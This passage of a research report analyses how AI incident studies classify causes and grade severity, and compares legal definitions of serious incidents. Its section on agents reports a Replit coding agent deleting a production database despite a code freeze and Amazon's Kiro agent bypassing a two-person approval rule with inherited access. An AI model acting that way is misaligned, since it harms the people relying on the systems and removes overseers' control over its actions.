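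But high agreement shows only that coders applied a rule consistently. This study's "system failure" label combines false or misleading information, lack of robustness and security vulnerabilities, so it includes systems that someone attacked. To count everyday errors, a researcher would have to remove those cases, even if the coders agreed on how to label them.

### What each count supports

Raji and colleagues, Hoffmann, and Allmendinger and colleagues all lend some support to the view that AI does harm mainly because it does not work. AI failures made up 44.5 per cent of Hoffmann's sample, and system failures made up 42 per cent of the sample linked to SEC filings. These figures are close partly by coincidence, because the categories differ. Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure, while the SEC-linked study puts discrimination in a separate category and counts attacks as system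 failures. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) also account for 76 per cent of the incidents in that study. Its sample excludes government schemes such as Robodebt unless a listed company supplied or ran the system. It also excludes OpenAI, which has more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Hoffmann's figure better supports a general claim, which is that system error is the most common mechanism in the AIID, though perhaps not in a majority of cases.

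The counts give little support to the view that people fail to oversee AI. The child study attributes many incidents to deployment, but these mostly involve unsuitable products and broken rules. For example, Snap put its chatbot My AI into an app with many young users, where the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues call this a violation of contextual norms, although it could also be described as the model giving a child the wrong answer. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* attributes many of its incidents to poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law, but it covers only privacy and ethics. The strongest evidence about oversight comes from inquiries and crash investigations, where investigators reconstructed the whole chain of events. Short database entries rarely contain enough detail for that.

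Malicious use ranks first only among the generative AI cases, and even there it appears in just 40 per cent. That share is a good reason for a regulator to worry about deepfakes, but the 56 fabrications are more relevant than the 198 malicious uses to a hospital or court deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answers.

Leaving malicious use aside, fabrication is the most common label for wrong outputs in the generative AI sample, ahead of failures to meet users' expectations or the norms of the setting (36 cases), failed safety features (13) and lapses of common sense (2). In the child study, which covers AI of all kinds, general unreliability is the main cause in 128 cases and fabrication in 47. So fabrication is the typical everyday error of chatbots, but these counts give no reason to think it is typical of AI as a whole.

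Counts of entries are also a poor measure of change over time, because a rise may only reflect wider use or more press interest. Like crash reports, the studies lack data on how often people used the systems without harm.

### When software acts by itself

Errors by AI agents are hard to classify under these schemes because an agent carries out actions as well as producing output. Wang and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. That July, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database, the live data on which the business ran, even though the founder had ordered a freeze on code changes. The agent later generated a statement that it had acted without permission, but a model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

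In the other case, Amazon engineers assigned the company's agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

Both were everyday errors, since people were using the agents for ordinary programming work and nobody was attacking them. Neither is known to have injured anyone or deprived anyone of their liberty, so neither meets this report's definition of serious harm. They would still count as AI incidents if the losses amounted to harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

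Agents change the share of wrong outputs that take effect before anyone corrects them. A lawyer has to file the invented cases, and a principal has to call the police, before those errors take effect. An agent needs no further human step, so the share can approach 100 per cent for any action its access rights allow. The founder learned about the deletion only when it was complete, and the customers who lost the cloud service in China had never dealt with the agent.

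Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure in the interaction between people and agents. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist in February 2023, although the journalist could end the conversation by closing the window. All 12 kinds of failure occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the agent took the lead. In some of the cases with more autonomy, the damage was irreversible. In others, people stopped supervising while the system still seemed to be working well, much as drivers using Autopilot did.

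The total of 695 is too low even for these two databases. The search relied on product names, tags and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the true total. All 23 fitted the existing 12 categories of failure, so the list of categories is probably more complete than the count of incidents.

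Wang and colleagues could not test which safeguards work best, because incident reports seldom record what approvals an agent needed or what it could access. The two cases from 2025 suggest that a system's design should limit what an agent can do, because an order or a rule may not stop it. The founder in the Replit case had given an order, and Amazon had a rule, but both agents still had the access they needed to go ahead. Without permission to delete live data, the agent could not have deleted the founder's database, however it interpreted his instructions.

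## How studies rate severity, and why their ratings differ

A count of incidents gives a fatal crash the same weight as an offensive translation. Identifying which errors did serious harm also requires grading the harm. The grade depends heavily on the scale and on how the rater fills gaps in the record, so two careful raters can rank the same two cases differently.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

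According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker grades every incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID), 1,600 so far. A language model does the grading in two steps (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The model first reads the press reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns a cause. In a second request, it receives only the list of harms to grade, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong grades. The model also writes a short justification for each decision, so readers can often see where it went wrong.

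The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* grades each type of harm separately, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The original ten types come from a taxonomy by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Hoffmann's study. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

MIT FutureTech, a research group, publishes criteria for the original ten types, based on work by CSET and Mylius. It wrote them out for experts who were forecasting future harm from AI. Three of the ten columns matter most for everyday errors:

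| Grade | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or limited restrictions |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands |
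| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to a million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands or more |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Complete abolition of rights, or a global catastrophe |

The severity grades are very uneven. One death gets the same grade as 99 deaths, leaving someone paralysed counts as "minor" harm, and a loss of $50 billion has no grade.

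The rights column fits wrongful arrests particularly badly. Angela Lipps's months in jail were a severe restriction, which suggests grade 2, but that grade also requires thousands of victims, so a strict rater would have to choose grade 1. If the tracker applies similar criteria, a search for its "severe or catastrophic" cases will miss nearly every individual arrest, debt and death that investigators have examined closely.

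### How far to trust the grades

Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity grade one or two points away from the one a human would give. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later, more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and separately graded all ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, conventionally considered only "fair", on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

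The reviewers then settled their differences, and several language models agreed with the joint grades at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is a decent argument for letting a model do the grading, but much weaker evidence that the grades are right, because the reviewers had agreed so little.

Some of the low agreement may come from how kappa is calculated. Most types of harm are absent from most incidents, so most grades are 1, and when nearly all grades are the same, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Ten incidents are also too few for a precise figure.

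The MIT AI Risk Initiative sensibly warns readers of its tracker that it has not yet completed a systematic validation, that voluntary reporting biases the sample, and that they should treat patterns as indicative.

### Severe cases by cause

The tracker puts each incident in one of seven domains. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the totals for the 1,498 incidents in a copy of the data from 10 June 2026:

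| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

These totals cover incidents of every severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that, over the past five years, malicious actors have accounted for a significantly larger share of the incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories at once. The tracker's written findings don't include percentages for these incidents.

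Requiring harm in several categories for a severe rating favours scams over fatal crashes. A deepfake scam can score for financial loss, malicious content and privacy together, whereas a crash that kills someone may score only for physical harm. Ratings made this way therefore don't show that malicious use causes most severe harm.

The small number for human-computer interaction may also be too low. The model has to assign each incident to a single domain, so cases of over-reliance tend to be classified under another failure, as in the child-safety study. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in this domain, including delusions linked to ChatGPT, rose in 2025 while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell. Reports of malicious use grew most, increasing eightfold since 2022.

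The share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The share could fall even if the number of such failures rose, because systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

### What the concentration study measures

Giudici and colleagues wanted a way to decide which harms deserve attention first. They used a fuller version of the tracker's data, in which each type of harm has three grades. *Direct* severity covers harm reported as a direct result of the incident, *indirect* severity covers knock-on harm, and *inferred* severity covers further harm deduced from the description. In a wrongful arrest, time in a cell might be direct harm and losing a job indirect harm. There are ten types of harm, so each incident has 30 grades.

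Their first measure shows how far the grades for each type of harm lean towards the top of the scale. It uses only the order of the grades, so the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. For direct harm, malicious content ranks first (0.359), civil rights second (0.316), physical harm seventh (0.273) and environmental harm last (0.250).

Most of the grades are low, even for types of harm near the top. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have grade 1. Ten have grade 5, which means a loss of at least $100 billion on MIT FutureTech's criteria. It is hard to think of ten AI incidents that cost anyone that much, so either the model overestimated some losses or the tracker applied looser criteria.

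The second measure adapts the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Here it measures how unevenly the incidents are distributed across grades 1 to 5:

1. Make a table for one type of harm, with a row for each grade and columns for direct, indirect and inferred severity. Each cell holds a number of incidents.
2. Divide every number by the average of its column.
3. Treat each row as a point in three-dimensional space and measure its distance from every other row.
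4. Add up the distances, counting each pair of rows twice, and divide by 150, which is 2 × 3 columns × 5² rows.

Environmental harm ranks highest on this index (0.461), followed by infrastructure (0.459), property (0.450), physical harm (0.438) and harm to democracy (0.420). Malicious content ranks lowest (0.359). Giudici and colleagues suggest that the leading categories may deserve closer study, but warn that a high value does not by itself mean a harm is more severe or more common.

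The warning matters more than the suggestion. Suppose none of the 1,498 incidents caused any of the three types of harm, so that all had grade 1 in every column. After step 2, the first row would be (5, 5, 5) and the other four would be (0, 0, 0). The distance from the first row to each of the others would be √75, or about 8.66. Eight such distances total 69.3, and dividing by 150 gives 0.462.

Environmental harm therefore scores 0.461, almost the same as the 0.462 that a harm that never happened would score. Only one incident has had a grade above 1 for direct environmental damage, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The index would also be 0.462 if all 1,498 incidents had grade 5, because it doesn't depend on which grade the incidents share.

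This explains why the second ranking is almost the reverse of the first. It mostly lists harms that reported incidents rarely cause, and using it to set priorities would be a mistake. It also cannot show whether a few disasters account for most of the severe harm. That would require adding up deaths or losses and calculating what share came from the worst incidents.

### One death and one debt scheme

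An older CSET scale gives each incident one overall grade: negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines an incident as "severe" if a small number of people were killed or gravely injured, or if financial, social or political interests were "significantly disrupted" at a regional or national scale. "Moderate" covers injuries without deaths, and cases where financial interests were "materially affected".

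Joshua Brown's death in his Tesla and the rule-based Robodebt scheme show how the scales differ, and the facts of both cases are well established. The Robodebt refunds totalled A$746 million for about 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each. The grades below are based on the scales' published definitions and are not official ratings.

| Case | MIT FutureTech's criteria | Older CSET scale |
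|---|---|---|
| Brown's death | 3, substantial | Severe |
| Robodebt as one incident | 4, severe, for financial loss | Probably severe |
| One average Robodebt refund | 1, negligible | Minor or moderate |

Robodebt ranks above the death on the first scale and probably ties with it on the second. If each debt counts as a separate incident, the death ranks higher on both. A rater using the CSET scale could also defend rating the whole scheme either "moderate" or "critical", because the scale separates those levels with words such as "materially", "significantly" and "seriously".

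Mylius says that the tracker's grades are not meant to be equivalent across categories, so a 4 for financial harm is not necessarily worse than a 3 for physical harm. But the tracker also lets users sort incidents by their highest grade in any category, which treats the categories as comparable. So does MIT FutureTech's instruction to its experts to use the highest level when several harms were possible.

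The financial criteria also ignore how much the victim can afford to lose. A debt of A$1,960 that is a nuisance to a company can be a crisis for someone on unemployment benefit. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a different measure of severity, notes that the MIT ratings do not specify which groups suffered each harm. Adjusting for what victims can afford would raise the severity ratings of many of the welfare cases.

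### Choices behind a grade

Scales differ on whether to count harm that nearly happened. The police search of Taki Allen caused no physical injury, which suggests grade 1 for physical harm on MIT FutureTech's criteria. CSET's older scale also counts people who were "almost" gravely injured or killed, so a rater who thought the officers had come close to shooting could call the same search "severe". In their study of generative AI, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case when reports left out facts. That is a cautious rule for planning, but it makes poorly documented incidents look worse than well-documented ones.

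Deciding where an incident starts and ends can be just as difficult. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear when the tax authority introduced the flawed software or when the harm to families ended, if it has. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to describe the tension between recording one large event and giving every family its own entry. A single entry shows how big the scandal was but hides how much the harm varied, from a repayable debt to losing custody of a child. Separate entries would show this variation, but each would look small, and most of the families have no press coverage to base an entry on.

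Some harms may never score high in any single category. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) used ten real cases to test rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. Psychological harm from chatbots scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine the scores. The researchers could escalate it only by treating many conversations as one case. They compare this with an EU law that requires financial firms to group technical failures that share a root cause. Under a similar rule for public agencies, Robodebt would have counted as one large incident from the start.

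Whether the AI caused the harm is even harder to judge. The AIID accepts alleged harm, and a rater who accepts an allegation will grade the injury at its full severity. The fatal Tesla crash into a Texas house, for example, still merits grade 3, but it is no longer good evidence of an Autopilot error because investigators reportedly found that the driver had overridden the system. Robodebt's grade for physical harm similarly depends on whether the rater attributes any suicides to the notices.

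In CSET's older ratings, eight of the 100 incidents involved a death, but at most seven have a grade of severe or critical, so at least one fatal incident has a lower grade or an "unclear" one. Uncertainty about cause may explain this.

Paeth and colleagues argue that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, even with mandatory reporting. A company may not have kept the relevant logs or may not know how a customer modified its system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. They do not think this should discourage incident reporting, since aviation has managed with similar uncertainty. They describe a taxonomy that marks each finding as either "known" or "potential".

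A single severity number can't show how certain the cause of a harm is, so ratings would be more useful if they stated this separately. A rating for Bowen Wan's death, for example, could state that the harm was fatal, that stopping her epilepsy drug very probably contributed, and that no court has yet decided what part ChatGPT played.

### When the law calls an incident serious

Legal definitions avoid some of these problems because they only set a threshold that an incident either meets or doesn't. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates serious AI incidents from ordinary ones, and the European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents very similarly in Article 3(49). Both cover harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly.

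| Type of harm | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Life and health | Death, or serious harm to health | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights |
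| Other | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

One death meets either definition. The main difference is that the EU definition does not require an infringement of rights to be serious. The Dutch risk model used nationality unlawfully, so a similar system in future could meet the EU definition even if nobody had to repay anything. Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, which does not cover software that only applies rules written by people.

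Gomez and colleagues argue that the EU definition is hard to apply. A developer would have to know every relevant obligation and recognise an infringement from its own data. The definition also doesn't specify how bad an injury must be to count as "serious harm".

One threshold in California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, is precise but too high for any of the chatbot deaths described in the lawsuits to meet. It requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

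The OECD definition does not require anyone to report incidents, and the OECD's own incident monitor does not always apply it. For example, the monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers several deaths but lists the severity only as "AI incident".

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they establish that their system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. They normally have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Requiring only a reasonable likelihood is sensible, since proving the cause can take years.

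The duty will have little practical effect for some time. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions about welfare benefits, and the later one applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents, so that duty could cover a death linked to a leading chatbot.

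Researchers may learn little from the reports because, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, providers of high-risk systems must send them to the authorities, not the public. Unless the authorities publish them, people outside government will still be grading severity from news stories and court documents.
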